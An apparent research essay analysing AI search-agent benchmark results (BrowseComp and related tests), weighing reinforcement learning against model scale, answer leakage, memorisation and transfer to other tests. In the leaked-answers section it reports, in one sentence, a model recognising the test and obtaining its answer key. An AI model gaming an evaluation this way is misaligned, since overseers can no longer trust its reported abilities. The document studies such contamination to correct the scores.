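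Li and colleagues measured how often WebSailor succeeded in one attempt (pass@1) and in at least one of three (pass@3), before and after RL. Before RL, pass@1 was far below pass@3 on BrowseComp, so the agent often found an answer in one attempt and missed it in the next. RL improved both, but pass@1 rose by a much larger proportion. They conclude that RL reinforced strategies that worked and removed ones that didn't, so that a single attempt came close to the best the model could do.

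This fits the reliability view, but three attempts are too few to confirm it. Take an invented agent that has a 20% chance on each of 30 questions and no chance on another 70. RL doubles its pass@1, which could happen in several ways:

| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 6% | 14.6% | 30% |
| The chance on the same 30 questions rises to 40% | 12% | 23.5% | 30% |
| The agent gains a 20% chance on 30 new questions | 12% | 29.3% | 60% |
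| The agent learns to solve 6 new questions every time | 12% | 20.6% | 36% |

In the first change, the agent only becomes more reliable, and pass@1 rises proportionally more than pass@3, as in WebSailor. Pass@1 also rises proportionally more in the last row, where the agent has learned to solve questions it could not solve at all before. Only a large number of attempts can distinguish the two cases, because pass@64 stays at 30% in the first and rises in the last. OpenAI ran deep research 64 times on each question, but it has published no matching result from before the agent's training.

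Li and colleagues got a weak result from RL without imitation. This gives the reliability view some support, because the model apparently didn't discover the strategies in the imitation examples through RL alone. DR Tulu 2's success with RL alone is also compatible with this view, since a more capable base model may already have the necessary skills but use them unreliably.

For BrowseComp, the distinction matters less than it seems, because a long search can turn a small gain in reliability into a large gain in accuracy. Suppose a question requires 20 good decisions in a row and a single mistake ruins the attempt. These are the chances of success:

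| Chance of making each decision well | Chance of answering correctly |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 97% | 54% |

An agent that learns to make each decision well 97% of the time instead of 80% goes from failing almost every question to solving more than half of them, without gaining any new skills. The effect is less extreme for real agents because they can recover from some mistakes. Even so, RL could cause a jump like the one from 1.9% to 51.5% just by making existing skills more reliable.

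## What does the size of the base model contribute?

Training can raise a fixed network's score by tens of points, but a larger network might have done as well without that training. Larger base models contain more knowledge and tend to make fewer mistakes, which matters when one bad decision can ruin a long search. If scale caused the 2025 jump, a much larger model should do well on BrowseComp once it has a browser, even without training on long searches. Size should make little difference until a model has learned to search if agentic RL caused the jump.

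### How strong is the evidence from GPT-4.5?

People who doubt that scale was the cause usually point to GPT-4.5. OpenAI's chief research officer described it as the "next order of magnitude" in scale, according to The Decoder, yet it scored near zero on BrowseComp. The additional scale did improve its recall of facts. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 scored 62.5% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. But better recall helped little with facts as obscure as those in BrowseComp.

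GPT-4.5's near-zero score is weak evidence about the effect of scale if the model couldn't search during the test, and published accounts disagree about whether it could. InfoQ lists it among the models without browsing, while Weights & Biases describes GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 together as having browsing, which is true of GPT-4o. InfoQ is probably right, because it classifies each model separately. OpenAI could have tested GPT-4.5 with search, since the model had search in ChatGPT from the day it came out.

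OpenAI also presented scale and RL as compatible, predicting in its announcement that models like GPT-4.5 would be a stronger foundation for agents that use tools. Results in the same announcement show that a large chat model can beat a small reasoning model on some practical work. On SWE-Lancer Diamond, a set of freelance programming jobs, GPT-4.5 scored 32.6% and o3-mini 10.8%. But on SWE-Bench Verified, another programming test, o3-mini scored 61.0% and GPT-4.5 38.0%.

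GPT-5 is better evidence because it has a score with browsing (54.9%). Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on training after pretraining. If so, a model can pass 50% on BrowseComp with less training computation than GPT-4.5 used. Epoch AI also roughly estimates that the methods behind reasoning models let developers cut pretraining computation tenfold without losing performance.

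OpenAI built deep research from an early version of o3. In the same analysis, Epoch AI lists o3 among the leading models that used less than about three times as much training computation as GPT-4. Deep research therefore probably didn't owe its score to an enormous base model. Epoch AI's figures are outside estimates, though, and training computation is only a rough guide to a model's size.

### One recipe at several sizes

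A more direct test is to train models of different sizes in the same way. Li and colleagues did this for WebSailor with four Qwen2.5 models. *MiroThinker* (2025), a paper from the research group MiroMind, describes another agent in three sizes, each trained first by imitation, then on pairs of better and worse attempts, and finally by RL.

| Parameters | WebSailor | MiroThinker v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
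| 3 billion | 3.3% | No model |
| 7 or 8 billion | 6.7% | 31.1% |
| 30 or 32 billion | 10.5% | 41.2% |
| 72 billion | 12.0% | 47.1% |

Larger models did better in both families. The gain for each doubling of the number of parameters, N, is

gain per doubling = (score of larger − score of smaller) / log₂(N of larger / N of smaller)

WebSailor's largest model has 24 times as many parameters as its smallest (about 4.6 doublings) and scores 8.7 points higher, or 1.9 points per doubling.

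Two more pairs of models allow the same calculation. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) describes the first, a later MiroThinker in two sizes. Both sizes are built on Qwen3 models that use only some of their parameters for each token. The larger probably has 235 billion parameters, since that is the size of the biggest such model in the original Qwen3 release. The second pair is OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which Chen and colleagues tested on BrowseComp-Plus, the version with a fixed document collection. For this pair, the table uses the results at high effort with the stronger retriever.

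| Family | Parameters | Scores | Points per doubling | Odds per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor | 3 to 72 billion | 3.3% to 12.0% | 1.9 | × 1.35 |
| MiroThinker v1.0 | 8 to 72 billion | 31.1% to 47.1% | 5.0 | × 1.24 |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | 30 to about 235 billion | 67.9% to 74.0% | 2.1 | × 1.11 |
| gpt-oss | 20 to 120 billion | 34.6% to 42.9% | 3.2 | × 1.15 |

A doubling therefore adds about two to five points. None of these is a pure measure of size:

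- MiroThinker v1.0 mixes two generations of base model. Its 72-billion-parameter version presumably uses the older Qwen2.5, since Qwen3 has no model of that size, so the gain from size alone may be larger.
- The 30-billion-parameter MiroThinker v1.0 is presumably built on the Qwen3 model that uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token. By that count it is smaller than the 8-billion-parameter version, which it beats by 10 points.
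- The smaller MiroThinker-1.7 learned some of its preferences from a stronger model, which probably narrowed the gap.

Scores differ much more between the two recipes than between model sizes. The 8-billion-parameter MiroThinker scored 19 points more than the 72-billion-parameter WebSailor. At 72 billion parameters, WebSailor scored 12.0% and MiroThinker scored 47.1%, though both probably started from the same base model, Qwen2.5. The two agents differed in their limits as well as their training, since WebSailor could make at most 30 tool calls and MiroThinker could take up to 600 turns.

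In *MiroThinker*, the final RL stage raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score by 8 to 10 points on average across four tests. At five points per doubling of parameters, this is roughly the gain from making the model three to four times as large. More computation at answer time can produce an even larger gain. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* reports that the larger model's score rose from 74.0% to 85.9% in a mode that checks its own steps and evidence, using 16 times the computation.

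These rates allow a guess at GPT-4.5's missing score. WebSailor's rate is the highest of the four when measured in odds. If GPT-4.5 had ten times as many parameters as GPT-4o, that rate would raise GPT-4o's 1.9% with browsing to about 5%. Reaching 51.5% at the same rate would take a network roughly 10,000 times larger than GPT-4o. However, the rates come from agents that had already learned to search, and size may affect chat models differently.

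### Small trained agents against larger models

Several small agents have beaten models many times their size on BrowseComp. Li and colleagues point out that WebSailor-7B, at 6.7%, scored more than twice as high as either of two 32-billion-parameter agents trained on easier questions. The 8-billion-parameter version of MiroThinker scored 31.1%, while the *MiroThinker* paper lists 7.4% for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Moonshot had trained Kimi K2 to use tools in general, so size and general training with tools were evidently not enough for a high score.

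REDSearcher, with 30 billion parameters, scored 42.1% without context management, while the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.5% in a simple search loop. The workflow in *BrowseMaster* closes much of that gap without retraining. In 2026 Chen and colleagues got 44.6%, slightly more than REDSearcher, from the 4-billion-parameter DR-Tulu2-4B.

The scores of large open models also rose sharply while their size stayed the same.

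| Model | Parameters | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, simple search loop | 671 billion | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, first reported score | 671 billion | 40.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, later report | 671 billion | 51.4% |
| Kimi K2, September 2025 | About 1 trillion | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | About 1 trillion | 60.2% |

Kimi K2's rise of almost 53 points in two months is about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and deep research. Moonshot and DeepSeek achieved their gains without a larger network, but they changed their models' training and probably also their tools and limits, so the gains can't all be credited to RL.

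Small agents still depend partly on large models for their training. MiroMind used DeepSeek-V3.1 and other leading models to produce the searches that MiroThinker learned to imitate. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the training tasks and GPT-5 to write the programs that graded many of them. Epoch AI asks whether the computation that went into a large model should also be counted for a small model that learns from its output. If it should, some of the improvement that seems to come from training the small model comes indirectly from the large model's scale.

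Large models again outperform small ones when both have had agentic training. The table combines scores from Xie and colleagues, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, and *SearchArt* (2026), which is about training search agents and lists results for many models.

| Model | Parameters | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| QUEST-35B | 35 billion | 64.6% |
| MiroThinker-1.7-mini | 30 billion | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 73.2% |
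| MiroThinker-1.7 | About 235 billion | 74.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 230 billion | 76.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | About 1 trillion | 78.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Not published | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not published | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not published | 85.9% |

Models with more than 200 billion parameters scored about 5 to 14 points higher than those with 30 to 35 billion. Among the largest open models, size does not predict rank well. Kimi K2.5 has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3.5-397B but scored about the same. On BrowseComp-Plus, *SearchArt* lists 62.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 58.3% for the larger Qwen3.5-397B.

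Averages over many tests can hide the lead that large models have on BrowseComp. Chen and colleagues found that DR-Tulu2-4B averaged only 0.9 points below Qwen3.5-397B, a model nearly 100 times its size, across ten research tests. On BrowseComp, DR-Tulu2-4B scored 44.6%, which is 34 points below the score listed for Qwen3.5-397B, though the two scores come from different setups.

### Two pairs from BrowseComp-Plus

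The shared setup of BrowseComp-Plus makes models easier to compare. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 are one useful pair in the tests by Chen and colleagues. Anthropic doesn't publish the models' sizes, but Opus is its larger and more expensive line.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, stronger retriever | 36.75% | 36.14% |
| Accuracy, keyword retriever | 14.34% | 15.54% |
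| Searches per question, stronger retriever | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| Evidence documents found, stronger retriever | 47.3% | 50.8% |

With the stronger retriever, Opus and Sonnet differ in accuracy by about five questions out of 830, well within sampling error. Opus found slightly more of the evidence but stopped searching almost as early as Sonnet. This fits the view that a larger network adds little when neither model has learned to keep searching. Anthropic may also have trained the two differently in ways that cancelled out the benefit of size.

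The gpt-oss models show that persistence can outweigh size. The 20-billion-parameter model at high effort made about 24 searches per question and scored 34.6%, while the 120-billion-parameter model at low effort made about two and scored 24.9%.

At equal effort, the larger model always scored higher, by 8 to 12 points with the stronger retriever, and it used fewer searches at medium and high effort. At high effort it found only slightly more of the evidence than the smaller model, 52.6% against 49.3%, so much of its advantage probably came from making better use of what it found. The effort setting changed scores by 18 to 21 points, about twice as much as size did. But effort measures computation at answer time, and we can't tell from comparing these two models what RL contributed to either.

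### Why size and RL are hard to separate

RL trains a model on groups of attempts that include both successes and failures, and a stronger base model produces more of these mixed groups at the start of training. For example, a small model might solve each training question 3.3% of the time and a large one 12% of the time, which are the BrowseComp scores of the smallest and largest WebSailor models. With eight attempts per group, 24% of the small model's groups would be mixed, compared with 64% of the large model's. The large model would get nearly three times as many mixed groups from the same number of attempts, so part of the improvement from RL would be due to the base model.

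The large model loses this advantage on questions it always solves. Because teams choose questions to suit the model, two sizes with "the same recipe" may have been trained on different questions.

RL helps more when the model starts with a high success rate, and using a larger model is only one way to raise that rate. RL alone worked for DR-Tulu2-4B but gave poor results on the older 32-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues used, so a stronger base model is not necessarily a larger one.

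The two causes are also linked because RL takes more computation on a larger model. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI didn't apply its new training methods at GPT-4.5's scale because experiments on a model that large take too much time and computation. RL is especially demanding because the model has to run through every practice attempt. In 2025, the models with the most RL were therefore often not the largest ones, regardless of whether scale helps. GPT-4.5's low score partly reflects OpenAI's choice not to use those methods on it.

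Deep research was built on an early version of o3, which already combined a capable base model with RL for reasoning. A weaker starting model might have learned much less from the same browsing tasks.

### The experiment that would settle it

The cleanest test would cross model size with agentic training. In its simplest form it needs four agents: a small and a large model from the same generation, each with and without agentic RL. All four would use the same search engine, page reader and limits. The interaction between size and training is

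I = (L₁ − L₀) − (S₁ − S₀)

where L and S are the log-odds of a correct answer for the large and small model, and 1 and 0 mean with and without agentic RL. If I is zero, RL multiplies the odds of success by the same factor at both sizes. A positive value means that the large model gains more, so some of the improvement depends on having both scale and RL. Log-odds are preferable to percentage points because untrained models score so close to zero.

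To give both models the same training, the researchers would have to choose between equal numbers of attempts and equal computation, because each attempt takes more computation on the large model. They would also need to train another pair of agents only by imitation, to separate the effect of RL from the effect of good examples.

Some studies have carried out parts of this design. The table includes two from earlier sections, the *CAFE* experiments with self-criticism and Nguyen and colleagues' work on reasoning models with search tools.

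| Models and test | Small, untrained | Small, trained | Large, untrained | Large, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CAFE*, 3 and 7 billion, seven easier tests | 11.0% | 47.1% | 38.1% | 49.7% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 8 and 32 billion, FRAMES | 58.8% | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
| WebSailor, 3 and 32 billion, BrowseComp | Not reported | 3.3% | 0.1% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4.5 as the large model, BrowseComp with browsing | 1.9% (GPT-4o) | Not reported | Not reported | Never built, as far as is known |

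Only the first two rows are complete. In *CAFE*, the smaller model gained far more from imitation and RL together, which cut the gap between the sizes from 27 points to under 3. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, RL multiplied the odds by about 1.2 at both sizes, though the two models came from different lines. Neither result suggests that RL needs a large model to work, but both tests are much easier than BrowseComp, where a small model may start with too few successes to learn from.

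*DAGent* (2026), a study of how agents plan their research, comes close to the full design on BrowseComp-Plus. It tests Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters without further training, but applies RL only to the smallest. It turns off the models' long chains of thought, and doing so may hold back the larger ones. Its test set has only 150 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points.

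Deep research doesn't appear in the last row because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the network behind it is closer in size to GPT-4o or to GPT-4.5. OpenAI could fill one gap cheaply by running GPT-4.5 with a browser. A score of around 5% would make it very unlikely that scale alone caused the jump. A score above 30% would mean the usual argument from GPT-4.5 was wrong.

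## Do the scores measure a general research skill?

The training experiments use BrowseComp scores as a measure of skill at web research. A high score could mislead for three separate reasons:

- The agent may have found or memorised leaked answers.
- Its developers may have trained it on questions of the same form, so that it is good at this kind of puzzle in particular.
- It may have learned a real search skill that doesn't carry over to other research, such as writing a report.

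### Leaked answers

An agent can come across a leaked answer during a search, and developers can check its records for this. In March 2026 Anthropic ran an improved check on its BrowseComp results and found cases that its first check had missed. The changelog in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the corrected scores. Anthropic made slightly larger corrections for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

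| System | New cases found | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, team | 11 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, team | 11 | 82.62% | 82.07% |

In two runs, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the test and obtained its answer key.

Anthropic marked the new cases wrong for the single agents, but for the teams it blocked the leaks and reran the questions. The Opus team still answered 8 of the 11 correctly and the Sonnet team 5, so agents don't always need the leaked answers they find.

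Leaks affect some other agents more. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) tested five open agents with and without a filter that blocks sites known to host test questions and any search or web address that names the test. They counted an attempt as leaked only if a program flagged a suspicious request and a language model confirmed that the returned page closely matched the question.

| Agent | Leaked attempts | Score on those questions, no filter | Score on those questions, with filter | Drop in overall score |
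|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 5.1 points |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 2.7 points |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 0.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 0.5 points |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 0.1 points |

The overall drop is roughly the share of leaked attempts multiplied by the fall in accuracy on those questions. For Agents-A1, that is 11.2% of 45.1 points, or 5.1 points.

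Leaks are likely to become more common as BrowseComp gets older. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* that leaks raised scores on six medical tests by up to 4%. The older tests leaked most, and on one of them an agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions.

Leaks barely affect the 2025 jump, because OpenAI tested deep research before publishing the questions. Even if deep research had lost as much as Agents-A1 did, its lead over GPT-4o would have fallen only from 49.6 points to 44.5. But leaks can easily change the order of scores above 90%. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lead over GPT-6 Astra is smaller than Anthropic's correction to Sonnet 4.6's single-agent score.

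### How much do models answer from memory?

A filter can't block what a model already knows. Researchers measure this knowledge by asking the questions again without tools. The table adds newer results to OpenAI's original ones. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from *Section 6*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for that model. Those for GPT-5.5 and the small open agents come from Pang and colleagues, and the last two rows come from *LiveBrowseComp*.

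| Model | Score without tools | How the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.6% | One attempt |
| o1 | 9.9% | One attempt |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24.0% | No written reasoning |
| GPT-5.5 | Up to 28% | One reply |
| Small open agents built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1.5% on average | One reply |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.4% | Right at least once in four attempts |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | Right at least once in four attempts |

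The last two scores are higher than single-attempt scores would be. MiniMax M2.5 could average as little as 11% per attempt and still reach 44.5% over four attempts.

A model can answer a BrowseComp question correctly from memory without having seen leaked test material. The facts behind the questions were on the web before OpenAI wrote them, and a model with broader knowledge will have picked up more of those facts. *Section 6* suggests that leaked test material contributed only to a limited extent to Mythos Preview's 24.0%. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that contamination, which used to enter mainly in later training, now reaches pretrained base models too. This will make it harder to tell ordinary knowledge from leaked answers.

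*REDSearcher*, whose own agent did worst without tools, suggests that the gain from tools measures search skill better than the final score does. Over four attempts, tools added 49.4 points to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score and 28.5 to MiniMax M2.5's, although their final scores were only about three points apart. But the gain can understate the search skill of a model that already knows many of the answers, since it might have found many of them by searching if it hadn't known them.

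Knowledge can also shorten a search, because the agent may only have to confirm a guess. This may be one reason Mythos Preview scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 (86.9% against 83.7%) while using about a fifth as many tokens per question.

Memory probably explains only a small part of deep research's lead in 2025. OpenAI hasn't published the agent's score without tools, but if that score were close to o1's, memory alone would account for about 10 of the agent's 51.5 points. The agent could have earned more points by guessing answers and then confirming them on the web, but we can't tell how many.

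### Scores on fresh questions

Another way to limit the role of memory is to ask about recent events. *LiveBrowseComp* contains 335 questions written by people, each of which depends on an obscure fact from the 90 days before the test was built. Without tools, all the models it tested scored below 2%. With tools, they did much worse than on BrowseComp in the same setup. These are six of the 11 models:

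| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 points |

People solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the fresh ones, so the fresh questions don't seem harder to research. Models most likely scored lower on them because they could no longer start from what they already knew. The length of their searches also suggests this. Agents answered a cluster of BrowseComp questions in very few turns, but they answered few of the fresh questions that quickly.

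The ranking changed too. DeepSeek-V3.2 was 16.6 points behind GLM 5.1 on BrowseComp but 3.7 points ahead on the fresh questions. Across the 11 models, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.74 (1 would mean the same order), compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH. With so few models, the difference could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues built EvoBrowseComp, using AI agents to write 400 English and 400 Chinese questions based on facts from 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the English set, scoring 46.2% with tools and 9.0% without. Three other models scored 23 to 28 points lower than their developers had reported for BrowseComp.

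Part of that drop comes from the test's limit of 40 tool calls. At its highest effort setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded the limit on 75.5% of the English questions and scored 16.5%. At a lower setting, it exceeded the limit about half as often and scored 34.5%. Faulty questions may also lower scores, since only 87.8% of a sample passed all the human checks.

These tests suggest that BrowseComp scores from 2026 overstate how well agents find things they know nothing about. They also show that agents have real search skill, since the best model found 43% of the answers on LiveBrowseComp with almost no help from memory, more than people found. Neither test includes GPT-4o or deep research, so they can't show how much of this skill appeared in early 2025.

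### Training on questions of the same form

Many developers, including Pang and colleagues, train their agents on synthetic questions that resemble BrowseComp's. Deep research had reportedly been trained on similar tasks too, while GPT-4o had not. This training is fair because the agent still has to find new answers on the test. Machine learning researchers also usually train and test on the same type of problem.

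Some of what an agent learns from this practice could be specific to the format. Every BrowseComp question has a short answer, and the clues are supposed to be true. An agent that has learned this can safely keep searching until something fits every clue. In ordinary research, a user's request may contain a mistake, or the answer may not exist. In those cases, the same persistence would waste time or lead the agent to force an answer.

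Other habits, such as rephrasing a failed query or checking a claim against a second source, should be useful in any research. To find out how much of the gain is general, we have to give the same agents different kinds of tests.

### Do the gains carry over to other tests?

Pang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, first by imitation and then by RL, and tested it after each stage. One of the tests, BrowseComp-ZH, uses the same kind of question as BrowseComp, so it mainly tests whether the skill carries over to Chinese. The others are less similar to BrowseComp: xbench-DeepSearch is another Chinese search test, GAIA covers a wider range of assistant tasks, and Seal-0 has questions with conflicting or misleading search results.

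| Test | Starting model | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 18.3% | 55.5% | 61.6% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 32.1% | 59.5% | 64.0% |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 36.0% | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| GAIA, text questions | 60.2% | 63.1% | 75.7% |
| Seal-0 | 28.8% | 34.2% | 50.0% |

Imitation added 37 and 27 points on the two BrowseComp tests but only 3 to 8 on the other tests. RL added 5 to 6 points on the BrowseComp tests, 6 on xbench-DeepSearch, and 13 to 16 on GAIA and Seal-0. For this agent, imitation mostly taught skills specific to BrowseComp's kind of question, while RL improved performance more broadly. A BrowseComp score alone would therefore understate RL's contribution.

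This result comes from one agent, and some of the tests are small. The GAIA set has 103 questions, so a score of 75.7% has a margin of error of about 8 points. The result also depended on the RL method. A simpler version of the method, without context management, raised the Seal-0 score by 7.2 points but lowered the BrowseComp score by 8.5, apparently because long searches overflowed the model's input limit.

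Pang and colleagues compared the finished agent with Qwen3.6-27B, a general model with three times as many parameters, in the same harness. The comparison shows that the agent is still specialised.

| Test | Trained 9B agent | Qwen3.6-27B | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 61.6% | 52.0% | 9.6 points |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 64.0% | 52.1% | 11.9 points |
| LiveBrowseComp | 31.3% | 29.3% | 2.0 points |
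| GAIA, text questions | 75.7% | 73.8% | 1.9 points |
| Seal-0 | 50.0% | 48.6% | 1.4 points |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 50.0% | 50.0% | None |

The agent is about ten points ahead on the two older BrowseComp tests and roughly level on everything else, including the fresh questions.

*REDSearcher* reports a similar limit. Its mid-training raised the agent's BrowseComp score by 5.7 points but lowered its score on Humanity's Last Exam, the test of expert knowledge, by one point. The finished agent scored 7.6 points below o3 on BrowseComp but 9.6 points above it on GAIA, so one test can't substitute for the other. Deep research also had a much smaller lead on GAIA than on BrowseComp when it launched.

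*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research* describes DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter agent trained directly on long answers instead of short, checkable questions. It did substantially better than existing open agents on four report-writing tests. This shows that training on reports improves report writing, but it doesn't rule out that training on short questions helps too.

DR Tulu 2 is the broadest recent test of whether RL can produce a general research agent. Chen and colleagues trained its 4-billion-parameter model by RL alone on general web questions, company filings and scientific literature. The model averaged 49.3% across ten research tests, compared with 39.6% for the best earlier open agent, and beat the other open agents on nine of the ten. It scored 57.8% on FinSearchComp, which tests financial search, and 39.0% on FrontierScience-Research, which tests scientific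 research tasks.

As Chen and colleagues added science and finance to the training, the average score kept rising, and some of the gains were on tests in subjects outside the training. This is good evidence that skills learned through RL can carry over to new subjects. But the training was deliberately varied, so the result doesn't show that practice on BrowseComp-style questions alone would have had the same effect.

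DR Tulu 2 also shows that a BrowseComp score can be a poor guide to an agent's wider ability. It scored much lower than the larger Qwen3.5-397B on BrowseComp but nearly matched its average across all ten tests, so it must have done slightly better on average on the other nine.

Among the strongest models, those that score high on one research test now also score high on others. Anthropic reported 88.0% on BrowseComp for Claude Mythos 5 working alone and 93.3% for a team. The model also scored 94.2% on DeepSearchQA, which asks for complete lists of answers, and 86.4% on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks based on real users' requests. The DRACO score is imprecise, because changing the model that grades the reports can move scores by 10 to 25 points. Mythos 5 is also strong in general, so these results don't show that learning to search made it better at writing reports.

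### Do agents know when they are wrong?

Good research also includes knowing which findings to trust, which BrowseComp's accuracy score doesn't measure. Two agents might both answer 60% of the questions correctly, but if one of them marks its wrong answers as doubtful, its user knows which ones to check.

OpenAI's 2025 results show large calibration errors for both GPT-4o and deep research. The exact figures are unreliable, but they don't suggest that deep research judged its own answers as well as it searched.

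An experiment in *LiveBrowseComp* gives some indirect evidence about newer models. It used BrowseComp-Plus, the version with a fixed document collection, and removed every document that supported the right answer. The agents could still search but found only irrelevant or misleading pages. The table shows how often three of the six models were right at least once in four attempts.

| Model | No tools | Search with the evidence removed |
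|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |

All six models did worse with this search tool than with no tools, and their average fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents use search mainly to confirm their own guesses, and that a failed search leads them away from correct ones. The drop could also reflect justified doubt, since a careful agent should doubt an answer when a long search finds no support for it. The test can't distinguish such doubt from confusion, because it counts only right answers and doesn't record the agents' confidence.

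The agents also made poor use of the good evidence they found. With the full collection, four models used supporting evidence within three rounds of finding it in only 25% to 32% of cases. Some of that evidence may have repeated what they already knew, but the low rates suggest that by 2026 agents had become much better at finding the right page than at recognising the evidence on it.
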